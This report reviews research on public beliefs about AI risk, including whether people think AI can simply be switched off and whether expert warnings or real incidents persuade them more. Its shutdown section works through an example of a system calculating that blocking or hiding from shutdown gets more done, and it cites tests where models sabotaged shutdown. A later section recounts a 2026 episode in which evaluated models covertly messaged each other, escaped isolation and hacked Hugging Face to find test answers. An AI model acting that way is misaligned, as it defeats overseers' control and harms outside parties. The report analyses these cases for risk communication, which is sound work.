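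The belief that AI follows built-in rules may be easier to correct through explanation than the beliefs climate scientists faced. It comes from people's experience with machines, and no political party or church seems to require it.

### Old ideas don't go away

People who learn the science seem to keep the intuition it was supposed to replace. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked adults with years of science education to judge statements as quickly as they could. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* gives examples of the kind they used. People are slower to confirm that air is composed of matter than that rocks are, because air doesn't seem like matter, although they could easily give the scientific answer if simply asked.

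Under time pressure, people also make outright mistakes. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* reports that rushed university students, like preschool children, classify some moving objects as alive and some plants as not alive. Expert biologists make the same kind of error about plants.

Many of these ideas survive because they are useful. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* gives the example of the common belief that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. This belief is wrong, but anyone who has moved a hand towards a stove knows that closer usually means hotter. The idea that machines follow their programmers' rules gets the same kind of support every time somebody uses a cash machine or washing machine.

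After a good explanation of training, people may still hold the old idea that AI follows built-in rules alongside the new one, and which one they use could depend on how long they have to think. Someone might explain training well to a friend, then tell a pollster who allows a few seconds for each question that AI does only what it is told. To detect both ideas, a researcher would need to ask for a quick answer and a considered one, preferably some weeks after the lesson. Telling people where the old idea is right may also help them keep the two separate, for example by saying, "That's true of your washing machine, but developers make chatbots differently."

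People also overrate how well they understand the things they use. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step explanation of how some of them work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices.

People may accept "They'll have programmed it not to do that" as an explanation until someone asks what the line of code would be, how it would define harm, and whether it would stop a surgeon from operating. After spending a minute trying to answer these questions, they may be more open to hearing how AI is trained.

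But people can feel less sure without changing their minds. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported that people who had to explain how a policy would work became less confident that they understood it and more moderate in their opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three experiments to check this. Their participants also rated their understanding lower, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

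This research is also a reason to be careful with the rise in self-rated AI literacy that Fan and colleagues found, because a player who has learned how complicated training is might rate their own literacy lower than before.

### Experts who already know how training works

AI experts disagree about whether AI can be controlled, so knowledge of training does not settle the question. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers, who all knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms. Their opinions tended to fall into two groups, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

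| Statement | All experts who agree | Safety researchers (average, 1–5) | Academics (average, 1–5) | Industry (average, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
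| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who expected AI to remain a tool were more likely to call the risks overstated. Even so, 77% of the experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

This disagreement has little to do with built-in rules. One respondent wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". An expert can know that nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand and still see no reason to expect trouble from it. Similarly, a good explanation could correct the misconception among members of the public and leave them just as confident that people will stay in control.

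Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with safety arguments. He asked experts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Of those who knew it, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

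That difference is weak evidence. The better-informed group had only about 23 people, so chance could easily produce a 12-point gap. People who are worried about AI also have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Field also randomly assigned the experts one of four short readings, among them an argument by Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention catastrophic risk. Opinions about risk and control hardly changed. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

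### Plain words, and what they leave out

Practitioners advise against public use of the terms that Field's experts didn't recognise. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk" and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide from the campaign group ControlAI, recommends everyday analogies and warns against technical or academic language. Neither guide cites a test of this advice, and no known experiment has compared explanations of AI risk with and without jargon.

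Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, gave 650 people short texts about technologies such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Those who read versions full of jargon found them harder to process and reported less interest in science. Offering definitions of the jargon didn't solve the problem. These results are about engagement, so they don't show whether people learned more from the plain versions.

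Removing jargon can also remove the explanation. The Center for AI Safety reduces its case to two points: many experts expect AI far smarter than humans soon, and there is a good chance that people won't be able to control it. Both are easy to follow, but neither explains why control might fail. Someone who believes AI follows built-in rules will want to know why the company can't just program it to behave.

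An answer doesn't need technical terms either. This one takes about five seconds to say: "Nobody writes its behaviour. The company scores its answers, and sometimes a bad answer gets a good score." Researchers could add those two sentences to the Center's version for a randomly chosen half of readers, then ask all the readers whether a company could make its AI safe by writing a rule into it, and why.

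## Does the belief that AI can simply be switched off survive explanation?

People who learn that nobody writes out an AI system's behaviour can still feel safe if they believe its owners could always switch it off. No known study has asked members of the public whether people could shut down an advanced AI system, explained why they might fail, and then asked again. In a June 2026 poll, 86% of likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch, but wanting one does not mean they expect it to work.

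"Just turn it off" can mean any of these:

- People can shut down a given machine today.
- Somebody with the authority to shut the system down would notice the danger in time, and would be able and willing to act.
- A capable system would not work to prevent it.

A good explanation should not dispute that machines can be switched off, because that is true. The claims about people and about the system's behaviour are much less certain.

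### What pulling the plug achieves

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse how AI could lead to catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail. They treat the off switch as a safeguard that often works. When a model runs on known computers, its operators can disconnect it, withdraw its permissions or shut down the hardware.

Switching off an AI system may not stop the harm it has started. For example, a system that orders medicines for 300 pharmacies might spend several weeks cancelling orders for drugs that sell slowly. The operator can turn it off in a second, but that won't refill the shelves. If the wholesalers' software has already responded by cutting its orders to manufacturers, the shortage will get worse for a while even after the system is off.

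Several copies of a system may also be running in different data centres or countries. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping one copy ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or somebody can stop them too. They don't conclude that such a system is uncontrollable. Its operators can isolate the parts from one another and agree on how to shut them all down, but they must do this before an emergency.

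### Somebody has to press it

Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible intervention as a sequence: detect, understand, decide, intervene. Suppose each step goes right nine times in ten, and that success at one step has no effect on the next. (Both assumptions are invented.) The chance that all four go right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

So a switch that always works when somebody presses it could still fail to prevent the harm about a third of the time. In practice, the steps overlap, and operators can skip some of them. For example, an automatic limit could block any pharmacy order that cuts a drug by more than half, without anyone understanding why the system placed the order.

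Deciding to switch the system off may be the hardest step. The pharmacy chain's manager has noticed the cancellations, but the staff who used to order by hand left two years ago. If she turns the system off on Friday, some patients may have no insulin on Monday. She has full authority to do it, but might sensibly wait for more evidence. The system hasn't resisted her, so this is closer to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control.

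People do sometimes accept serious disruption for safety, as when aviation regulators have grounded whole fleets of airliners. An organisation can also make shutdown less disruptive by keeping a separate backup, retaining people who know how to do the work, and practising the changeover, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend. Whether somebody would act in time therefore depends a good deal on preparation, and a person who trusts a well-run hospital to shut an AI system down in time isn't misunderstanding AI.

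### Why almost any goal favours staying on

A system that plans ahead can have a reason to resist shutdown without having any feelings about it, because it usually gets more done if it stays on. People often assume that a machine would resist only if it were afraid to die.

Suppose a museum has an AI system that transcribes old letters, and that training has left it aiming to finish as many as possible by Friday. It can finish 1,000 if nobody interrupts it. If somebody switches it off on Wednesday, it will have finished 400. It estimates a 30% chance of that happening, so if it leaves the switch alone, the number it can expect to finish is

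0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 400 = 820

Suppose the system could also prevent anyone from switching it off, but doing so would take as long as transcribing 50 letters. It would then finish 950. A system that chooses whichever plan gets more letters done will choose to prevent the shutdown. The same is true if its aim is to make money or cure a disease. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, answers the question "Why can't we just unplug it?" by explaining that shutting the system down would hinder its objectives, whatever they are.

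Having a reason to stay on doesn't always make interfering with the switch worthwhile. If the museum's system put the chance of shutdown at only 1%, it could expect to finish 994 letters by leaving the switch alone, compared with 950 by interfering. Its best plan would then be to carry on and avoid alarming anyone. This is reassuring if the system has nothing to hide, but if it is doing something its owners would object to, hiding that may be the easiest way to stay on.

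Developers could also train the system to be averse to interfering. If that aversion were equivalent to losing 200 letters, the value of the plan to prevent shutdown would fall from 950 to 750, and the system would leave the switch alone. This is sensible, but graders can penalise only the interference they notice, so training might instead produce a system that interferes when it is unlikely to be caught.

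Some goals, such as a task that ends at six o'clock, give a system no reason to stay on. To resist being switched off, a system also has to be able to plan, know that somebody might switch it off, and have some way to prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that staying in operation could help a system achieve other aims, but say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must resist intervention. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that some leading models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests, though this falls far short of stopping an operator who can cut the power.

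### Wanting a switch and trusting one

The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 86% agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," while 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, and it was lowest among voters under 35, at 74%.

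This is a measure of policy support. It does not show whether people think shutdown is easy, because people with opposite beliefs can give the same answer:

| | Thinks a switch would work | Thinks a switch might fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants a guaranteed switch** | "It's simple, so they have no excuse for leaving it out." | "They might not be able to stop it, so make them prove they can." |
| **Doesn't want one** | "They can already pull the plug. Why make a rule about it?" | "It would only give people false confidence. Don't build the thing." |

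The 86% is the total for the top row. The poll would give the same result whether 70% of voters were in the top left box and 16% in the top right, or the other way round.

The word "guaranteed" makes the answers even harder to interpret. A guaranteed switch works by definition, so somebody who doubts that engineers could build one can still agree that there should be one. The AI Policy Institute also acknowledges that its question did not specify a mechanism. It describes three possible points of control: access to the specialised chips that an AI system runs on, access to the model (which a company can withdraw from its customers), and the data centre's power and network connections. Voters may therefore have had different mechanisms in mind, such as a physical button or a licensing scheme for chips.

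In answer to another question in the same survey, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Since 84 + 86 − 100 = 70, at least 70% must have agreed with both statements, but they may not all belong in the right-hand column. The statement about Congress combines two claims, so some people may have agreed mainly because they want Congress to do something. Others may think we could lose control because nobody has made companies install a switch, and they belong in the left-hand column.

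Support might be lower if the question mentioned any drawbacks. The Institute included objections in most of its policy questions, but not in the one about the switch, which came straight after two other statements about control. The alternatives a question offers can also change support considerably. In the Institute's question on data centres, support for banning a local one was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety rules.

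Even so, most people probably do want an off switch. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 77% preferred a statement calling for human control and a dependable off switch, while 11% preferred one arguing that hard control rules slow progress and block useful systems. The more popular statement also called for companies to be honest about what their AI can do, which may have attracted some people. When respondents were asked only whether operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, 83% agreed, most of them strongly.

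Participants in message tests by Engagious (2026) supported six policies, including a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

The Institute's question is therefore a poor way to test an explanation. A good explanation of why shutdown might fail could move everyone in the top left box to the top right, and the result would still be 86%. A researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

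### Who has answered the question directly?

Severin Field came closest to asking about this belief directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Of those surveyed, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. Because of the word "always", an expert who expected shutdown to work 99 times in 100 could reasonably disagree, so the 65% who didn't agree aren't necessarily all pessimists.

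Among experts who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. With about 25 people in the better-informed group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Learning about the problem may weaken the belief, but safety researchers could account for much of the gap. If all ten or so of them were in the better-informed group and none agreed, then about 4 of the other 15 did, or 27%, and the remaining 14-point gap could easily be chance. People who already doubt the off switch may also be more likely to study oversight.

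The short readings that Field gave the experts hardly changed their beliefs, but the groups were small. He also doesn't report a separate figure for the statement about turning AI off after the readings.

Public surveys have asked related questions, but not whether people believe AI can simply be switched off. Fewer than half of the adults in the Bryson Gillette survey knew that AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown, but a person could know this and still expect the operator to succeed in shutting it down. In the Yahoo and YouGov poll, 63% thought it likely that humans "won't be able to control [AI] anymore" (wording as reported by Android Central). Some may have thought that no off switch would work, and others that AI would be so widespread that nobody would dare to use one.

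The experiment by Hou and colleagues came closest to testing whether reading an article changes the belief that AI can be switched off, because its later questions included the statement that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. But the researchers combined that statement with others into one measure of concern, and the alarming articles covered several dangers, so the result doesn't establish whether explaining the problem of shutdown changed anyone's mind about it.

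### The replies in use

Writers on AI risk have several standard answers to "just turn it off", and each invites a fairly obvious response.

| Reply | Likely response | Tested on the public? |
|---|---|---|
| It could have copies elsewhere | A copy needs somewhere to run | No |
| Too much would depend on it | Then keep a backup | No |
| It could persuade its operators not to | Choose operators who won't listen | No |
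| It would have a reason to prevent it | Then train it not to | Only within a longer text |

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* responds to this belief by suggesting that a superintelligent system could duplicate itself and spread its code across the internet. This answers people who imagine a single computer that can be unplugged, as one respondent to the Rethink Priorities survey did. But the most powerful systems need specialised hardware, so a copy on a stolen laptop would be of little use to them. The reply also sounds like a film plot unless the listener already knows why a system would copy itself.

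*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that growing reliance on AI could make shutting it down disruptive or even impossible. This argument doesn't assume that the system would resist, and anyone whose employer has been stuck with bad software for years will recognise the problem. It is perhaps the easiest reply to believe. But a listener who accepts it may still think that the system itself would never interfere, because they have learned why people might hesitate to switch it off but not how training can go wrong.

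The reply about persuasion takes several forms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares AI with Bitcoin and illegal websites, which nobody can permanently shut down because so many people are invested in keeping them going. It suggests that AI systems could attract devoted users or even fans, and that people might one day liken switching one off to murder. A simpler version is that the system only has to convince whoever controls the switch. It might tell the pharmacy manager, truthfully, that patients will suffer if she turns it off. The alarming articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues described simulated blackmail, a harsher way to influence an operator, but the experiment didn't test that material separately.

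*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also mentions that a catastrophe could unfold quickly and that AI development as a whole has no off switch. The potential speed is a good reason to have automatic limits as well as a person who can switch the system off. The point about development is true, but someone asking about one dangerous system wants to know whether its owner can stop it.

The reply about a system's own reasons is the only one included in a text that anyone has compared with others. That text is the explanation of literal goals in Noah Wilson's pilot. Wilson asked only about concern and support for regulation, so readers of that explanation may have learned a good deal about shutdown that the survey didn't detect.

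The reply about a system's own reasons probably has to come before the replies about copies and persuasion, because it explains why a system would copy itself or try to persuade people. It can be short: "You can switch off the machine. But a system that plans well will usually get more done if it stays on, so it has a reason to make sure you can't switch it off, or don't want to." Researchers could compare this version with the dependence reply alone and with no reply.

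### A question that would tell them apart

A survey could separate belief from demand by describing a situation before it mentions any policy:

A company's most powerful AI system starts causing harm that nobody intended. What do you think is most likely to happen?

- Somebody switches it off, and that stops the harm.
- The company could switch it off, but notices too late or puts it off because so many people rely on the system.
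- The company tries to switch it off, but the system finds a way to prevent it.
- Not sure.

The survey would then ask the AI Policy Institute's question about a guaranteed switch. Among people who want one, those who expect the company to switch the system off belong in the top left box of the table, and those who expect delay or interference belong in the top right. Half of the participants should get the two questions in the opposite order, in case answering one affects the answer to the other.

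To test an explanation, researchers would have a randomly chosen half of the participants read it before answering. They should also ask everyone to explain their answer, because a reader might learn to pick the most alarming option without being able to say why the system would interfere.

The evidence doesn't show whether explanation changes this belief, or even how many people hold it. The experts who know the most about AI safety are the least likely to think that people can always turn AI off, but they may have entered the field because they already doubted it. Research on other intuitive ideas suggests that even a good explanation would leave the belief partly intact, because people turn machines off every day.

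## Do people respond more to expert warnings or to real incidents?

Campaigners can cite expert warnings or real incidents instead of explaining why people might lose control of AI, but only one known test has tried both. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies left conservatives unconvinced. A few weeks later, an account of AI models breaking into another company made the danger seem real to both conservatives and liberals. The test was too small and too loosely controlled to settle which works better. It also measured how persuasive people found the messages, without checking whether they could explain why control had failed.

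### Reasons to believe an expert, and reasons not to

An authority cue is a mention of who holds a view, offered as a reason to believe it. Most people can't judge whether developers can control an AI system, just as most can't read an X-ray, and deferring to experts is usually sensible. But people don't learn from an authority cue why control might fail, so even a successful one raises their risk perception without improving their understanding.

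AI experts disagree widely in public about the risk, whereas radiologists mostly agree on whether a wrist is broken and gain nothing by finding a break. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. People who hear both may decide that experts are no help, or believe whichever one they already liked.

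Some of the best-known people warning about AI also run AI companies, which gives the public a reason to doubt their motives. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and found that 71% of voters saw AI as concerning or a big threat. They tried to word every question neutrally, yet several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. People this hostile to the industry may hear a chief executive's warning as an advertisement for a powerful product, or as a bid for rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

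Distrust can also make a warning more persuasive. One of those respondents wrote that AI was a mistake "and the creators of it have said so themselves". The warning seems to have counted for more with this person because it came from people with a reason to keep quiet. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that about half of Americans in the Politico poll of September 2026 said the AI leaders issuing warnings really believe them, which suggests that the public is split.

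Toscano and Stone also asked voters whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment won 60% agreement, compared with 38% for a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about AI's benefits for science, and 32% for the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation. Because the names were hidden, these figures measure only agreement with the words. Showing the names to a randomly chosen half of the sample would have allowed the researchers to measure how much the Pope's name adds.

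The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how wealthy donors spent about a decade funding efforts to convince elite institutions. Groups such as ControlAI now also pay popular video makers to talk about the risk from AI. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million. Viewers may well trust a presenter they have watched for years more than a professor they have never heard of. But these figures measure only reach, and no known experiment has tested whether such presenters change more minds about AI.

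### When the expert is less worried than the reader

The text on expert opinion came last of the eleven in the AI Impacts test. A commenter on the organisation's post suggested this was because the text reported that experts gave extinction a "substantial" chance, with 5% as the example, when the median participant had already put the risk at 11%.

Suppose that readers move a third of the way from their own estimate towards the experts' figure (the third is an assumption):

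new estimate = own estimate + (5 − own estimate) / 3

A reader who starts at 11% would drop to 9%, and one who starts at 23% would drop to 17%. Only readers who start below 5% would go up, for example from 2% to 3%. If this is what happened, the authority cue worked, and people's estimates fell because they deferred to experts who were less worried than they were.

The comment also suggests that people tend to give a higher figure than they believe, since the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If so, hearing 5% would give them a chance to correct themselves.

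This explanation is plausible but unproven. The text came last, but each group had only about 45 people, so that may be luck. The two figures also measure different things. Participants estimated the chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment, while the experts' 5% was for extinction alone, so a careful reader could accept the experts' figure and stay at 11%. The explanation could be tested with the data AI Impacts has published. If it is right, readers who started below 5% should have raised their estimates, and those who started above 5% should have lowered them.

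If the explanation is right, the same figure could raise one person's concern and lower another's. Hearing that experts put the danger at 5% might startle someone who thinks it is pure fantasy, but reassure someone who already loses sleep over it.

### What 97% of climate scientists can do

Climate researchers have tested the effect of citing experts far more thoroughly, usually by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), the largest international test, randomly assigned 10,527 people to read that message, a longer version of it, or an unrelated text.

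The table compares people who read the basic message with those who read the unrelated text. The last column imagines picking one person at random from each group, and gives the number of times in 100 that the reader of the message would give the higher answer. (This assumes that answers follow a bell curve, and 50 would mean no effect.)

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
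| How many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63 |
| Humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53 |
| Climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 |

The message taught people what scientists think, but it barely changed people's own views. The evidence slightly favoured the message having no effect on support for public action. Small effects can still be worthwhile when a message is a sentence long and can reach millions of people.

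The longer version, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, made people no more worried than the basic message did. Participants had already guessed about 84% on average, so they learned little from the figure. The researchers also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, because earlier studies found that even a little apparent dissent among scientists can weaken a message.

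That is discouraging for anyone writing a similar message about AI. More than three-quarters of the experts in Severin Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that is a much milder claim than "AI could kill everyone". A consensus message also works only if people underestimate expert agreement. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public underestimates how worried AI experts are, and if the explanation of the AI Impacts result is right, many people overestimate it.

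The climate results are more encouraging about distrustful audiences. People on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, apparently because they had started with lower ones. So citing experts doesn't necessarily fail with conservatives. But this result shows only that people learned that scientists agree, and they may still think the scientists are wrong. The researchers also recruited participants through social media, and most were university graduates.

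### A scientist or a journalist?

One randomised experiment on AI has varied who delivers the message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI's effect on the environment. The text was favourable or unfavourable and came from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

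The favourable text raised ratings by about 20 points when it came from the scientist and 21 when it came from the journalist. The unfavourable text lowered them by 28 and 30 points, respectively. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the experiment's many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be chance.

Content clearly mattered much more than the messenger in this experiment. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on science. The experiment didn't compare a scientist with someone selling a product, the comparison that matters for warnings from AI companies. It also measured opinions about energy use and regulation, which have little to do with control.

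Tests of AI warnings have not measured how much a speaker's fame changes a warning's effect. The news items that Alexia Georgiadis tested, which *Paper Summary* lists, included videos of warnings by Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but no group heard the same warning from someone unknown.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The incident Engagious used happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and mostly cut off from one another. But they found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

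Nobody had told the models to attack another company. In its technical report, OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

Most of the models had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

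Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI disclosed its own models' role five days later. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called it serious but its immediate consequences limited, and reported that observers saw it as the first real-world case of AI escaping control in the way researchers had long feared.

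Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how the story sounds. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and produced the one partly independent account. That account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also describes a hack that lasted several days and that the models coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

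### Three chief executives, then one hack

Engagious held two rounds of focus groups, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned dials as they listened to a script about AI.

The script began with problems that people already recognise, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat. Finally, it proposed six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a requirement that companies report worrying incidents.

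In the first round, the reason given for taking the future dangers seriously was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't say why, but conservatives may distrust these three men in particular, technology companies, or warnings of disaster in general.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect", with dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seeming plausible.

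Participants' perception of risk changed more than their support for policies. Participants in the first round had supported the six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so the incident had less room to change that support. Conservatives in the second round accepted regulation grudgingly and still preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently.

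The result is weak evidence that incidents persuade people better than experts do. Engagious gives neither scores nor group sizes, and focus groups are usually small. If, for example, 20 conservatives took part in each round and the message convinced 6 of them in July and 12 in August, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in nine.

Engagious also didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and the scripts differed in other ways. The first claimed that AI is making people dumber, which participants didn't believe of themselves. The second replaced this with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Sceptical listeners may relax when the speaker raises their doubt first, so that admission alone could have made the future dangers easier to take seriously.

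Even the central change, from expert warnings to a real incident, replaced a claim with a story. "Three chief executives are worried" gives people nothing to picture, while the account of the hack described a series of events and a victim. A fairer test would present the expert warning as a story of similar length, perhaps about a researcher who resigned over an alarming finding. It would also include a script with both the warnings and the incident, because campaigners can use both.

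Engagious, a consultancy, wrote the messages, tested them and reported the results, so it had an incentive to find that its second draft was better than its first. The finding may still be true. Engagious was candid about what had failed in July, and it says it hadn't foreseen the need for a real example, so it wasn't simply confirming what it expected. Someone else should repeat the test, with random assignment and a few hundred people for each script.

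### One victim or a thousand

Real incidents may persuade people because they are real, or because they are easy to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward for her honours thesis, that helps assess the second explanation.

Ward's team wrote short stories about several risks from AI, including biased facial recognition, fake videos, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single identifiable victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. For instance, a story about facial recognition could follow one man the police arrest by mistake, or report how often such arrests happen. The team asked 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks before and after reading one story.

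Readers' concern rose after every story, and it rose more when the story had an identifiable victim. Readers also rated those stories as more vivid. The researchers concluded that vividness explained the larger rise, based on a mediation analysis, which checks how much of the difference in concern remains after accounting for the difference in vividness.

That last step is less certain than the rest. The researchers randomly assigned the stories but couldn't assign how vivid readers found them, so some readers may have called a story vivid because it upset them. One commenter on the post also warned that results like these are easy to overgeneralise.

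These results are particularly hard to extend to loss of control. The stories were about people misusing AI or about faulty products, and the experiment measured concern, so it can't show whether anyone understood a risk better. Human extinction hasn't happened, so there are no victims to interview. The Hugging Face incident also had no identifiable victim in Ward's sense, since the models broke into a company and nobody was hurt, but it horrified many people who heard about it in August. A sequence of concrete events may be vivid enough without an identifiable victim.

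Ward's most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. This complicates Engagious' view that the Hugging Face account worked because science fiction had become reality. People may respond to anything they can picture, true or not. But a nerve agent is also much more frightening than a bad chatbot, so the story may have been compelling despite being invented. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell everyone about the same hack, present it to half of them as news and to the other half as a scenario, and explain the truth afterwards.

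### The warnings of September 2026

Several insiders gave warnings within a few days in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, which Altman and Musk endorsed.

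These warnings had advantages over the first Engagious script. Coxon had given up his job, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Hubinger admitted that his own company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His admission does not explain why alignment is hard, but it gives listeners something to think about besides a number.

The Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity began on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Express Tribune said the poll came "in the wake of" the industry's warnings. SmarterArticles went further and wrote that that week's events had changed the poll numbers.

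Belief that AI will destroy humanity may have risen over the year, but we can't tell from these polls because they asked different questions. The blog's earlier figure is from an October 2025 survey, in which 53% of Americans thought this outcome somewhat or very likely. The Politico poll asked how large the risk was. If "moderate risk" is treated as equivalent to "somewhat likely", the Politico figure is 63%, a rise of 10 points, but if only "significant" and "almost certain" count, it is 37%, a fall of 16 points.

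Even if concern did rise, the rise could not be attributed to the warnings alone. Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) describes the resignation and the Hugging Face hack as capturing public attention in the same week. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) attributes the burst of concern to the combination of the hack, the resignation and other insiders' high estimates of the risk. Each probably made the others more newsworthy. A resignation is a bigger story when a company's models have just attacked somebody, and reporters who covered the resignation had a reason to describe the hack again.

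People also heard opposing views. When asked about extinction on 11 September, President Trump said he had no such concerns, and he soon called the fears a hoax. His supporters may have followed his lead, so the polls could combine rising concern among some voters with falling concern among others.

Asking the same question in June, August and late September would have been more informative. The warnings had not yet been issued in August, so a rise by then would suggest that the hack was the cause. A later rise would be harder to interpret. The best time to test this may have passed. While most of the public knew of neither event, researchers could have told randomly chosen people about one or the other.

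### Learning that control can fail, or why

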